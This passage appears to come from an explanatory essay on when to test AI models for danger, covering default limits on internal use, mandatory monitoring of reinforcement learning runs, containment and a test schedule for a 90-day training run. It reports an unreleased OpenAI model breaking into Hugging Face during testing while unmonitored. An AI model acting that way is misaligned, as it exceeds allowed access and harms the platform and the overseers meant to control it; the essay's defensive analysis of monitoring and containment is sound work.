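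Limits on internal use protect against a wrong answer to any of the three questions, including one caused by a blind spot the tests share. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked AI companies when outside safety tests took place. Some answers put the tests before broad internal use and others put them after it. Another was that only the tests of cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came before it.

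Such limits work best when they apply by default, because they then don't depend on the developer correctly judging what a model can do. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. This uses roughly 20% extra compute, which is more than the fleet of ten small runs would use. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposes for reinforcement learning runs would likewise put the burden of proof on the developer.

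Waiting for tests will also hold developers back more if development speeds up. In OpenAI's framework, one sign of Critical self-improvement is a generational advance, like the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks. At that pace, a two-week assessment would take half as long as developing the next generation of models.

For the 90-day run, a reasonable low-cost plan would be a light test every 4.5 days, full assessments at two or three fixed points and after any alarm, and ten small runs before any major recipe change. The developer would keep the model contained until it had fully assessed the finished version. With the invented figures used earlier, a shared cause would still hide a dangerous skill from every test in 10% of cases. More checkpoints wouldn't reduce that figure, so the developer would have to put any further effort into new kinds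 of test or stronger containment.
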